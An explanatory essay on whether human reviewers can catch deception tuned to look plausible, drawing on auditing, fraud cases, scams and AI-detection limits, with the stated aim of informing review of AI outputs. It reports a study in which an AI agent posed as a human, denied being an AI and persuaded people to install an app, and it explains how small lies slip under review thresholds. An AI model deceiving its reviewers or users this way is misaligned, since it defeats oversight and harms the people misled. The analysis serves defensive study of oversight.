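# Can human reviewers catch deception that is built to look ordinary?

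## What a plausibility check can and cannot detect

People review much of what AI systems produce before anyone acts on it. For example, lawyers read draft contracts and programmers read proposed code changes. Reviewers rarely redo the work. They read through it and stop at whatever looks wrong, which is mostly whatever conflicts with their expectations. Reviewing this way catches many honest mistakes, but deception is harder to catch because whoever or whatever produces a falsehood can make it fit what the reviewer expects.

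Auditors, tax inspectors and medical journal editors were dealing with falsehoods built to look ordinary long before AI, and much of the evidence comes from their experience. The rest comes from psychology laboratories and experiments on AI models, where researchers know the right answer in advance and can count how many false answers reviewers accept.

A *plausibility check* is a review that accepts or questions an output by how well it fits what the reviewer already expects. In psychology, *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* describes "plausibility checking" as one of the most basic defences people have against false messages. Listeners compare a message with their existing beliefs, and the worse the fit, the more likely they are to reject it. Sperber and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, distinguish this from judging whether the source is competent and means well.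 They also point out that nobody can compare a new claim with everything they believe, so the comparison draws on the small part of memory that understanding the claim brings up anyway. A falsehood therefore only has to fit the few beliefs that are active while the reviewer reads, even if it contradicts much else that the reviewer knows.

Auditors do something similar on purpose. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of US listed companies, calls the method "analytical procedures". The auditor works out what a figure ought to be from plausible relationships in the data, for instance between total salaries and the number of staff, and looks into large differences. The PCAOB's *AS 2305*, the standard on the method, includes a warning that these procedures "alone are not well suited to detecting fraud". The reason is that managers can override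 the company's controls and adjust the accounts, and the adjustments may distort the very relationships that the auditor is studying. (The board proposed a new standard to supersede this one in June 2024, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Proposes Replacement of Standard Related to Substantive Analytical Procedures* (2024).)

A *tuned deception* is a falsehood that looks like an ordinary honest output. Someone may have designed it to look that way, or it may be what remained after odd-looking falsehoods were filtered out. A reviewer can judge such an output by its looks or use an *independent check*, whose result does not depend on whether the output seems likely. For example, an auditor can ask the bank to confirm a balance.

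### Plausibility and probability

It is tempting to treat a plausible output as a probably true one. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that the two can move in opposite directions. Their starting point was the conjunction rule, which holds that two things together can never be more probable than either one alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

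Two things can never be more probable together than either is alone, because every case of both is also a case of each. Tversky and Kahneman described to 142 students a woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of concern about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

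Expertise gave little protection against the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Practising physicians ranked symptoms by how likely they were in patients such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% of their rankings put an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of participants gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group gave an average estimate of 0.47% for the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension.

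Tversky and Kahneman explain this by resemblance. People judge how well an outcome matches their picture of a person or a situation, and a fitting detail or a cause improves the match. A lawyer who fills in guesses about a motive makes the case more coherent, they observe, although "such additions can only lower probability". The same holds for a false report. Its maker can add a mechanism, a reason for a small anomaly and a modest admission of uncertainty, and to a reviewer who goes by fit the report improves with each addition. (For a reviewer who looks things up, the effect runs the other way, since every added detail is one more thing that may turn out not to exist.)

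One objection to the experiment is that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had another group rate each statement on a scale of likelihood, which gives no reason for that reading, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. Other psychologists trace the result to the meanings people infer for a word like "probable", not to faulty reasoning. But a similar error appeared in a bet on dice that did not use the word. Of the students who played for real money, 65% bet on a sequence of rolls that could not be more likely than a shorter option on offer, because it contained that option. Even if the objection about wording is right, it does little to reassure anyone who depends on reviewers, because a reviewer who takes "is this probable?" to mean "does this make sense?" is carrying out a plausibility check.

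The paper notes that its problems were designed to draw out the error, so the percentages do not measure how common it is in everyday judgment. It also reports that the error was less common when questions asked for counts instead of percentages. When respondents were asked what percentage of surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second question the higher figure. When they were asked for the number out of 100 men instead, 25% did.

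### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Counting cases also helps with the arithmetic of review, which uses four quantities. The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are deceptive before any review. The *detection rate* is the share of deceptive outputs that the review flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of honest outputs that it flags. The detection rate divided by the false alarm rate is the *likelihood ratio* of a flag, which is how many times as often a flag appears on deceptive outputs as on honest ones. If the ratio is 1, a flag gives no information about whether an output is deceptive.

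Bayes' rule connects them. It is simplest in odds, meaning the number of deceptive outputs for each honest one:

$$\text{odds after the flag} = \text{odds before the flag} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are deceptive, and flag 10% of the honest ones. If the lies are careless, suppose they flag 60% of those too. They then flag 30 deceptive outputs and 95 honest ones, so about a quarter of the flags are right. If the lies instead match honest outputs in everything the reviewers look at, the reviewers flag only 10% of them, the same rate as for honest outputs.

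| | Careless lies | Lies that match honest outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged, out of 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Honest outputs flagged, out of 950 | 95 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30 of 125 (24%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Lies among the outputs that pass | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |

When lies are careless, the review more than halves the share of deceptive outputs among those that pass. When lies are built to look ordinary, that share stays at 5%, the same as before the review. Passing the review then gives a user no more reason to trust an output, even though the reviewers read everything and raised a hundred flags.

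Reviewers may not notice that they are missing lies. Suppose they investigate every flag properly and find five lies. They would find five if the outputs held 50 well-matched lies, and also if the outputs held only eight careless ones. The number of flags would be nearly the same, at 100 in the first case and about 104 in the second. A low count of confirmed lies is thus poor evidence that lies are rare, unless someone has separately measured the detection rate on outputs where the truth was already known.

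A likelihood ratio can also fall below 1, because honest work contains real surprises and a deceiver who avoids all surprises produces something smoother. If reviewers flag only 2% of such lies, 49 of the 50 pass and make up 5.4% of the passed outputs, so passing slightly raises the probability that an output is deceptive. For unaided people, the measured ratio is a little above 1. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) found that, across pooled laboratory studies, judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive.

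The base rate matters as much as the reviewer's skill. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. Its likelihood ratio is 19, far better than anything in the table above. The share of its flags that are correct is 95% if half the essays are AI-written, but falls to about 16% if one in a hundred is.

### The limit that overlap sets

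How far could a better reviewer improve on these numbers? There is an exact ceiling, and researchers on AI-text detection have done most to apply it to language. Write $P_D(x)$ for the probability that a deceptive output takes the form $x$, and $P_H(x)$ for the probability that an honest one does. A reviewing policy amounts to a choice of which forms to flag. Each flagged form adds $P_D(x)$ to the detection rate and $P_H(x)$ to the false alarm rate, so it adds $P_D(x) - P_H(x)$ to the gap between them. The gap is therefore widest when the reviewer flags every form that is commoner among lies than among honest outputs, and no others. That widest gap is the *total variation distance* between the two sets of outputs:

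$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_D(x) - P_H(x)| = 1 - \sum_x \min\{P_D(x), P_H(x)\}$$

The last sum is the overlap. The distance is 0 when the two sets look identical and 1 when no form occurs in both. For every reviewer, human or machine,

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate} \le TV$$

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) used the distance to bound the performance of any detector of AI text, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) restates the result in the form given here. The derivation does not depend on the two sets being human and AI writing, so the result also applies to honest and deceptive outputs.

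In the worked example, the detection rate for careless lies was 50 percentage points above the false alarm rate, so the distance between those lies and honest outputs is at least 0.5. At a distance of 0.05, reviewers who accept false alarms on 10% of honest outputs can detect at most 15% of lies, which is seven or eight of the 50. At a distance of zero, even skilled reviewers can't flag lies at a higher rate than honest outputs. But the distance limits only the difference between the two rates, and their ratio can still be large. Suppose one lie in twenty contains a slip that never occurs in honest work. The distance may be only 0.05, yet a reviewer who flags only that slip is right every time. That reviewer still misses the other nineteen lies, so the value of the check depends on how much damage they do.

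Real reviewers fall short of the ceiling because they do not know either distribution. Honest work also varies. Schnell points out that a schoolchild, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language all write differently. A deceiver needs to resemble only one kind of honest author, because the reviewer has to be fair to all of them.

Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the distance between human and AI text and found it smaller for more advanced language models. Their estimate does not measure how closely false outputs resemble true ones, though a model that can imitate human prose can presumably imitate an honest report too.

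Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics. A reviewer who sees many samples from one source can compare whole batches, and the distance between batches grows towards 1 as they get larger. If the distance between single samples is δ, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² samples, or about 400 when δ is 0.05. The result assumes independent samples that all come from the same source, so it suits the case of a student who hands in many AI-written sentences much better than that of a model that lies occasionally. If 5% of a model's outputs are lies and each lie is at a distance of 0.05 from honest output, the model's output as a whole is only 0.0025 from that of an honest model, and the same formula gives around 160,000 outputs. Even then, the reviewer would learn only that the model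 lies, not which outputs are lies.

A better solution is to change what the reviewer sees. The distance depends on what the reviewer observes, not on the lies alone. A real invoice and a forged one can be identical on paper but easy to tell apart once the reviewer also has the seller's records. Schnell points out that extra information can never make the best possible reviewer worse, though it may not help. He contrasts reading a finished text with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking questions. The interrogator can base each question on the last answer and look for questions that the two would answer most differently.

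The source of the extra information matters a great deal. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued HealthSouth, a large chain of surgery and rehabilitation centres, over false accounts. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, the auditors once questioned an invented addition to one facility's assets and asked for more evidence. The company's accounting staff found a genuine invoice for a similar amount from another facility, altered it and gave it to them. A visit to the facility would have distinguished a real purchase from an invented one, and the accounting staff could not have altered the result. For the same reason, the PCAOB asks auditors in its standard to consider whether their data came from independent sources outside the company.

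People who write fluent, expert-sounding prose usually know something about the subject. A model can produce the same prose without that knowledge, as *Beyond checking* notes, so reviewers of AI text have a particular reason to look outside it. One remedy the paper discusses is to find independent information about the text's sources.

### How large a lie can be

Even when a deception is tuned to pass it, a plausibility check limits how far the lie can depart from what the reviewer expects. This matters because a lie is useful only if it changes a decision, and a small lie may not be enough. Suppose a lender expects a firm to report profits of 100 and questions anything above 115. A firm that needs to report 110 to get the loan can do so falsely without being questioned, but one that needs to report 150 can't, at least not in one step. Sperber and colleagues argue along these lines that most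 communication is honest partly because listeners' vigilance narrows the range of situations in which dishonesty benefits the speaker.

This benefit does not show up in the flags, because liars had already scaled down the lies in the table's right-hand column to get them past the review. The review catches these lies no more often than chance, but they might have been far larger without it, so that column alone does not justify abolishing the review.

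The limit does have a weakness, which is that it runs from the reviewer's expectation and not from the truth. If the reviewer tolerates a deviation $t$, then

$$|\text{report} - \text{truth}| \le t + |\text{expectation} - \text{truth}|$$

and the last term can be enormous. For 2001, the SEC alleged, HealthSouth's real pre-tax income was $9 million and the company reported $434 million. The staff had aimed at the forecasts of Wall Street analysts, so the reported figure was the one that people expected. The true figure would have looked shocking.

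Small false entries can also add up to a large fraud. The SEC alleged that HealthSouth's staff knew the auditors questioned additions to a facility's assets only above a certain dollar amount, so they kept the false entries below it. They also varied the entries between facilities because equal increases would have looked suspicious. According to EBSCO's *HealthSouth scandal*, most of the invented items were under $5,000. By the third quarter of 2002, the false assets came to about $800 million, a tenth of the company's reported assets. Over some 1,800 facilities and nearly four years, that is an average of roughly $30,000 per facility per quarter. The company later paid $100 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, and Vogt (2005), in *HealthSouth to pay $100 million to resolve SEC charges*, reported that former executives had inflated earnings by nearly $2.7 billion in all.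 The PCAOB tells auditors in its standard to allow for this when they decide how large a difference to ignore, since several misstatements can together reach an unacceptable amount.

When each accepted figure becomes the baseline for the next, small lies multiply. Ten successive inflations of 15% give

$$1.15^{10} \approx 4.05$$

so a figure that began at 100 ends above 400, although no single step exceeded what the reviewer would let pass. Auditors are exposed to this whenever they form expectations from earlier periods' accounts, which is the first source that the PCAOB lists. It can also happen inside a single piece of work. A cost estimate that multiplies ten factors, each 15% too high, is out by the same factor of four, and a reviewer who considers the factors one at a time will find all ten reasonable. Comparing the end result with a baseline that the deceiver never touched would expose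 both. Comparing it with last year's accepted figure would not.

### Surprising truths

Reviewers can limit how far a figure drifts by tolerating smaller deviations, but they will then question more of the honest outputs, which also deviate from expectation. If they question anything more than 5% above expectation, ten steps can multiply a figure by only 1.6.

People already lean towards this error. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* describes how people taking advice favour their prior beliefs over what others tell them, which is sensible protection against unreliable advisers but stops them making the best use of good ones. *More than true or false* conjectures that, on contested scientific questions, agreement with a reader's beliefs may override factual accuracy in judgments of truth. A good argument can persuade a listener of a surprising truth by showing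 that it follows from things they already accept. But a deceiver can write arguments too, and a reviewer who judges an argument by how convincing it feels is still doing a plausibility check, on the argument instead of the claim.

A trusted source does not solve this problem either. In *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, readers rated plausible statements as more plausible when they came from a credible source, and implausible statements as less plausible. The readers were judging short stories, so applying the result to AI is a guess. If it holds, a model's ordinary-looking falsehoods will become easier to believe as the model gains a reputation for reliability, and true results that look wrong, such as a correct proof that contradicts an expert's intuition, will become harder to believe.

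The harm from flagging honest outputs depends on what happens to them next. If a flag leads to an independent check, a surprising but honest output still gets through after some delay. If reviewers discard everything they flag, then in the worked example they lose 95 honest outputs to stop 30 lies if the lies are careless, or only five if they are well made. Those 95 are the honest outputs that differed most from what the reviewers already believed, so the reviewers had the most to learn from them.

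## Two kinds of scam: the far-fetched letter and the ordinary-looking romance

Some deceivers do not want their lies to look ordinary. In the advance-fee scam, a stranger emails to say that a fortune is stuck in a foreign bank and offers a share of it for help moving it. Whoever agrees has to pay a fee first, then another, and the fortune never arrives. Most people delete the message after a line or two because they know the story. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, found that 51% of the emails on a website that collects them placed the money in Nigeria, the country most closely associated with the scam, and another 34% placed it elsewhere in West Africa.

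Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that the absurd story saves the scammers work. He did not think they were stupid, since people who can invent stolen millions, wicked in-laws and secret deposit boxes could also invent an address in Switzerland.

### Why an absurd letter can pay

Sending the email costs almost nothing. The work starts when somebody replies, because the scammer then has to write back, answer doubts and perhaps make phone calls. Many who reply will recognize the scam or refuse at the last moment to send money, which wastes the scammer's effort. Herley calls a person *viable* if the scammer would profit from pursuing them. He guesses that one person in 10,000 is viable for this scam, or perhaps one in 100,000 or fewer, and a scammer can't tell from an email address who is viable.

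The letter's wording filters out people who are unlikely to pay. Anyone who has seen the story before, looks it up or asks a sensible relative drops out before the scammer spends time or money on them. Few people still reply, but a much larger share of them will pay.

The argument can be put as a formula. Suppose a letter goes to $N$ people, of whom a share $d$ is viable. A share $a$ of the viable people reply, and a share $b$ of everyone else. Each viable person who replies brings in a net gain $G$, and each of the others wastes effort worth $C$. The scammer's profit is

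$$N\,[\,d\,a\,G - (1-d)\,b\,C\,]$$

which is above zero only if

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{C}{G} \times \frac{1-d}{d}$$

The left-hand side is a likelihood ratio in which a reply takes the place of a reviewer's flag. The right-hand side is how selective the letter must be to break even. With one viable person in 10,000, a gain of $2,000 and a cost of $20 per wasted reply, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 9,999, or about 100. If viable people were only fifty times as likely as others to reply, the letter would lose money.

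This affects how the letter is worded. In an example with invented numbers, two versions of the letter each go to a million people, 100 of whom are viable.

| | Absurd letter | Sensible letter |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people who reply | 30 | 60 |
| Other people who reply | 500 | 20,000 |
| Likelihood ratio of a reply | about 600 | about 30 |
| Profit if a wasted reply costs $20 | $50,000 | −$280,000 |
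| Profit if a wasted reply costs $0.20 | $59,900 | $116,000 |

At $20, the scammer finds twice as many victims with the sensible letter but loses money. Herley expects that a less outlandish version of a real scam letter would likewise almost certainly bring in more replies, including more from people the scam would work on, but less profit.

At $0.20, the required ratio falls to about 1, so the letter hardly needs to select at all, and the scammer now does better with the story that more people believe. That last step is an inference from the model, and no one has observed it. Herley covers the extreme case, writing that there is little point in restraint if a wasted attempt costs nothing, and he gives ordinary spam as an example.

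The same expression gives the most profitable wording as well as the break-even point. As a scammer makes the letter more sensible, each change brings in a new group of people, with more time-wasters among them than the last. The scammer should stop when the next group would cost more than it earns. In Herley's example, a victim is worth nine times the cost of a failed attempt, and the scammer can rank a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the scammer does best by pursuing 82% of the viable people and 18% of the rest. If one in a hundred is viable, those figures fall to 34% and 1.3%. The number of victims therefore falls by a factor of almost 24 when viable people become ten times rarer.

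A scammer without savings has to be choosier still. Suppose each attempt costs $20, a victim is worth 1,000 times that, and one in 1,000 of the people pursued will pay. There is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 attempts all fail, leaving the scammer $20,000 down. Cheap conversation would remove this worry too. Herley recommends defending against scammers by sending them plausible replies from people who will never pay. In one of his examples, making viable targets ten times rarer cuts the number of victims by a factor of 3,500. Cheap conversation would weaken this defence, because the fake replies only harm scammers if answering them is expensive.

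A far-fetched letter can work for a scammer who sends it to a million people and needs only thirty to fall for it. An AI model that has to get a false report past one particular reviewer can't wait for a more credulous one to come forward, so making the report absurd doesn't help. Absurd scams are therefore no reason to expect a deceptive model's outputs to look absurd.

### Evidence for and against the model

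Nobody seems to have tested the model directly. That would mean comparing how often people who answer absurd letters go on to pay with how often people who answer sensible ones do, and scammers don't publish those figures. Herley had only counts of the letters. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a commentary on Herley's paper, calls the missing success rates perhaps the paper's weakest point. Inboxes may be full of Nigerian letters from beginners who earn almost nothing, while a few scammers with better stories make most of the money.

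The commentary also offers other explanations for the wording. Early scammers were mostly Nigerian, and their friends and relatives copied what had worked, which would explain why Herley's count includes neighbouring countries. The location can also be useful because some victims travel to check the deal before they pay, and a Nigerian gang can stage a meeting with a fake minister far more easily at home than in Romania. The commentary proposes looking for scammers elsewhere who pretend to be in Nigeria, since they would have some reason for the extra effort. Finding some would not settle the matter, because they might choose Nigeria for its oil wealth, which makes the story better.

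The copying and selection explanations are compatible. Scammers may have copied the letter without understanding why it worked, and kept it because alternatives brought in too many time-wasters. Herley thinks scammers find the right level of selectivity more often by trial and error than by analysis.

Indirect evidence supports the premise that the letter puts most people off. In *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?*, Jakobsson and Yen (2015) showed 107 people eight emails and asked what the main risk in each one was. People answered correctly most often for the two traditional Nigerian letters. Naive answers were most common for four targeted scams, such as replies to someone's own small ad or job-seeking post, where 42% to 63% of people chose one. These people knew they were taking a test about risk, so they would probably do worse with their own email. The experiment tested only whether people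 recognize scams, not the model's more surprising claim about who pays.

Modic and Anderson's (2015) survey, *It's All Over but the Crying*, gets a little closer to that. It had 6,609 usable responses from people who found the questionnaire through a BBC article on the psychology of fraud, and it counted lost time and hope as losses, as well as money. 146 people had responded to an advance-fee email and 57 had lost something to one. If the 57 are among the 146, about 39% of those who responded lost something. The figure is 22% for phishing, where a supposed bank manager or system administrator asks for login details, and 40% for approaches from strangers looking for companionship. For fake auctions it is 80%, presumably because bidding is nearly the same as paying. Replies to advance-fee letters therefore led to losses more often than replies to some scams with less far-fetched stories, and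 less often than replies to others, which is weak support for the model at best.

The same figures cast doubt on how rare viable people are. The 57 who lost something are 0.86% of the sample. At that density, with a gain of $2,000 and a cost of $20, the required ratio is only 1.15, which leaves almost no case for an absurd letter. This is partly unfair to Herley, because an article about fraud attracts people with experience of it, and they were reporting on every advance-fee email they had ever had, not on one mailing. Still, his argument depends heavily on a density that nobody has measured.

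Another objection is to his description of the ideal victim as gullible. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post named after his paper, cites an account in which the victims were mainly well-educated people such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. If that account is right, "gullible" is the wrong word, but his arithmetic still holds, because the letter only has to attract people who will pay, whatever makes them do so.

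### Romance-baiting

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger makes contact, often with a text that seems meant for someone else, and becomes a friend or an online partner. After weeks or months of daily messages, the stranger recommends investing in cryptocurrency on a platform that the scammers control. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims, held between 2022 and 2025. Most of the insiders were trafficking survivors whom criminal gangs had forced to do this work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Another 30 were more senior, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

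The workers choose details that invite few questions. One survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because "most men wouldn't ask too many details" about it. A man who knows little about the industry has few beliefs that a false detail could contradict. The job also explained why the character had her own money and was not after his.

Weeks of conversation take much more work than an exchange of emails, so by Herley's reasoning these scammers ought to need strict screening. They screen by using the first few conversations to find out the target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team then decides whether to continue. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Because they can screen people with a few friendly questions, the story itself can be ordinary. A believable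 story can therefore be profitable even when the whole conversation takes a lot of work, as long as the opening takes little and the victims are worth a lot. Losses in this scam frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A cautious target might invest a small sum and try to withdraw it before risking more. Scammers plan for this by showing early gains on their platforms and often allowing a real withdrawal. Victims encounter invented fees, frozen accounts and "system errors" only later. The withdrawal isn't an independent check, because the scammers decide whether the money arrives, just as HealthSouth's staff decided which invoice the auditors saw. Scammers can also control what a target sees on a video call, and gangs now use face-swapping software for short "verification" calls. Asking a financial regulator about the platform would be a better test, because the scammers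 don't control the answer.

From late 2024 the interviewers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mostly to improve the tone of messages, translate them or draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. This qualifies the inference about $0.20 replies, since a machine was not yet the cheapest way to hold the conversation. Still, the incentive to automate is strong. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and gaining their trust, which is nearly all scripted text.

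### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could do the trust-building part of a romance scam. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to chat with each of two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. One partner was a person. The other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, models far behind those of late 2026. The agent waited before replying, split up its messages and made small typing errors. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI. Both partners followed agendas based on real scammers' playbooks, kept the relationship platonic, and on the last day tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

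Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app for the AI and 18% for the human. They also gave the AI higher trust scores (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The sample is small, and the percentages correspond to about ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. Everyone had both partners, so the comparison depends on those who complied with only one. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the difference comes down to six people, and an exact test gives p = 0.03. If one of the four declined the AI's app, p is 0.07. The higher compliance with the AI is suggestive, but a slightly different group of volunteers could have made the difference much smaller.

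The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not scammers, and they chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers, with months of practice and under threat of punishment, would probably do better. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some people may simply have wanted one more than the other. The study shows that an AI agent could pass for an ordinary acquaintance for a week and then get a favour from a good share of the people it had been talking to, but it does not establish that AI beats professional criminals at this. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and the rest were following instructions to keep talking, so the results are little evidence of how many strangers would have answered at all.

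The agent's mistakes are more informative than the percentages. At times it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, and participants accepted its apology for being forgetful. Some wondered how their partner knew so much. One asked outright whether the partner was using AI to answer, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. Nearly everyone who had doubts decided that the partner was human. They had noticed the oddities, but each one had an innocent explanation that was more familiar than the true one.

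Asking directly would not have helped. The researchers told three companies' models to play a human, then asked them five versions of the question "are you an AI?", 20 times each. The models kept up the pretence in all 300 answers.

At the end the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which. About 11 would have been right if the two had been indistinguishable, so the participants must have had useful evidence all week. They had no reason to use it, because they thought the chance of talking to a machine was close to zero and nobody had asked them to compare the two. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight, with people reinterpreting things they had earlier explained away. Hindsight can explain why the signs suddenly seemed obvious, but it can't by itself explain why people picked the right partner.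 A reviewer who is told that one of two reports is false has a much easier job than one who reads a single report and expects it to be true.

### What the filters flagged

AI companies offer filters that scan conversations for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues ran three of these filters on 250 AI-written romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days and ending before anyone asks for money. They report that the filters detected none of the dialogues.

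Google's and OpenAI's tools screen mainly for abusive language and missed every tax and online-shopping scam in the same test, so their failure on the romance dialogues is weak evidence of how ordinary those dialogues looked. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a better comparison. It flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which used threats and urgency, but only 2% of the romance dialogues.

OpenAI's tool flagged 47 of the 250 romance dialogues but only one of 250 ordinary chats. The researchers read the flagged romance dialogues and counted every flag as a mistake, because something innocent had triggered it, such as an affectionate joke misclassified as harassment. A likelihood ratio does not depend on the reason for a flag, though, and a ratio of 47 would be very high. But a single message was enough to flag a whole dialogue, and the romance dialogues ran to 30 to 50 turns a day for a week. Long, affectionate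 conversations might collect flags at that rate whether or not anyone is lying. Testing this would require running the tool on honest courtships of the same length.

Gressel and colleagues suggest that filters should follow a whole conversation and look for patterns that can't be seen in any single message, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. Scammers could respond by taking longer, or by splitting the conversation so that no filter sees all of it. They already move promising targets from dating sites to encrypted apps early on, and hand them over to a senior colleague when the talk turns to investment.

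### How people judge an offer

*The psychology of scams* (2009) investigated why people respond to scams. Lea, Fischer and Evans, psychologists at the University of Exeter, wrote it for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator. They found that many scams look as if they come from a real institution or an established business, and that people tend to go along with authority. According to the extracts in *The Psychology of Being Scammed* (Schneier, 2009), scams also appeal to greed, fear or the wish to be liked, and these feelings make people less inclined to think about the content. Lea's explanation, which the University of Exeter published with the findings, is that modern economic life is complicated and everyone relies on short cuts and rules of thumb.

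The Office of Fair Trading (2009) warned that good background knowledge of the subject of a scam offer can raise the risk of falling for it, because it makes people overconfident. Victims also tend to keep their decision to themselves, so they lose one of the few independent checks most people have, a friend or relative with no stake in the story.

People are often suspicious of unexplained generosity. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. In one, a man offered strangers a leftover cookie. When it was simply free, 39.4% ate it, compared with 20.5% when he also offered them $2 to eat it. In imagined situations, people suspected poison or drugs when a stranger offered them $100 to eat an ice cream, and kidnapping when they were offered money to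 accept a lift home from the airport. The researchers call these imagined drawbacks *phantom costs*. People infer them because they don't expect anyone to give money away for nothing.

By their account, people become suspicious when they expect the other side to look after its own interests, the offer breaks that expectation, and nothing else explains why. Giving a reason often removes the suspicion. In an experiment with cheap plane tickets, people were ten times more interested once they heard why the price was low, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Do people see overly good deals as too good to be true*. A liar can supply a sufficient explanation as easily as an honest seller can.

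This theory fits both scams well. The advance-fee letter offers millions to a stranger and gives a reason that most readers find ridiculous. In a romance-baiting scam, the investment tip comes from someone who seems to love the target and not to need their money. People expect lovers to be generous, so the target hardly expects self-interest. Vonasch and colleagues argue that suspicion depends on how far an offer departs from what is normal, not on its absolute size. The small early payouts can therefore help the scam by changing what seems normal before the large request arrives.

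People also respond to offers that they do not believe. In the survey by Modic and Anderson, 272 people rated phishing messages as plausible, but 917 had responded to one. For advance-fee emails, the numbers were 66 and 146. Hindsight may explain some of this gap, since people who have lost money to a scheme are unlikely to call it plausible in a questionnaire about fraud. But some of it looks like gambling, since someone who thinks a prize is probably fake may still consider a reply worth the trouble. The University of Plymouth's *Mass marketing scams* describes experiments in which the benefits and risks that people saw in an offer best predicted whether they would respond, and some people seemed to feel that answering a letter could do no harm.

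*Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* (2026) describes compliance as building up over many exchanges once the target has replied. Time pressure and repeated demands leave the target fewer chances to stop and verify, and after people have put in money or trust, a promise that they will get it back can lead them to pay more. Teaching people to judge the first message better would not address these later pressures.

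### The scams that people notice

Herley took his figure of 51% from a website of emails that people had recognised as scams. What ends up in such a collection depends on both which scams exist and which ones people recognise. Suppose that half of all scams are far-fetched and half look ordinary, and that people recognise 90% of the far-fetched ones and 10% of the others. Far-fetched scams then make up 90% of the collection, and anyone who studies it will conclude that scams are nearly always absurd. If they then look for absurdity, the scams they catch will seem to confirm that conclusion.

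In the experiment by Jakobsson and Yen, 77% of participants said they knew how to spot online scams, but 88% gave a naive answer about at least one of the seven scams they saw. Their confidence may have been justified for the kind of scam they had caught before. Official figures undercount victims, who are often too embarrassed or resigned to report what happened, and some never find out they were deceived.

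Automatic filters can pick up the same bias from their users. Jakobsson and Yen sent several hundred old scam emails to test accounts. One Gmail account, which automatically replied "Thanks!" to whatever reached its inbox, received 90% of them in that inbox. Two others, whose automatic replies had failed, received 2%. Three accounts is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the filter treated replies as a sign that the sender was trustworthy. If so, scams believable enough to get replies will also be more likely to reach other people's inboxes.

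Researchers can collect scams without waiting for someone to notice them. Jakobsson and Yen describe researchers who posted small ads on Craigslist, written to put off genuine buyers but not scammers. Almost anyone who replied was a scammer, however normal the message looked. Gressel and colleagues spoke to people who had carried out the scams, though only those who were out of danger and willing to talk. If a team that reviews AI outputs only has examples of deception that its own reviewers caught, those examples leave out whatever the reviewers missed, which is another reason to test reviewers on planted falsehoods.

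## Madoff's fund: examiners who did not confirm the trades

Bernard Madoff ran a respected trading firm in New York and had once chaired the NASDAQ stock market. He also managed other people's money, and in December 2008 he confessed that this part of his business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays investors out of their own money or later investors' money because there are no real profits. In the Senate Banking Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure to Identify the Bernard* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby put the fraud at $50 billion, a figure that included profits Madoff had invented.

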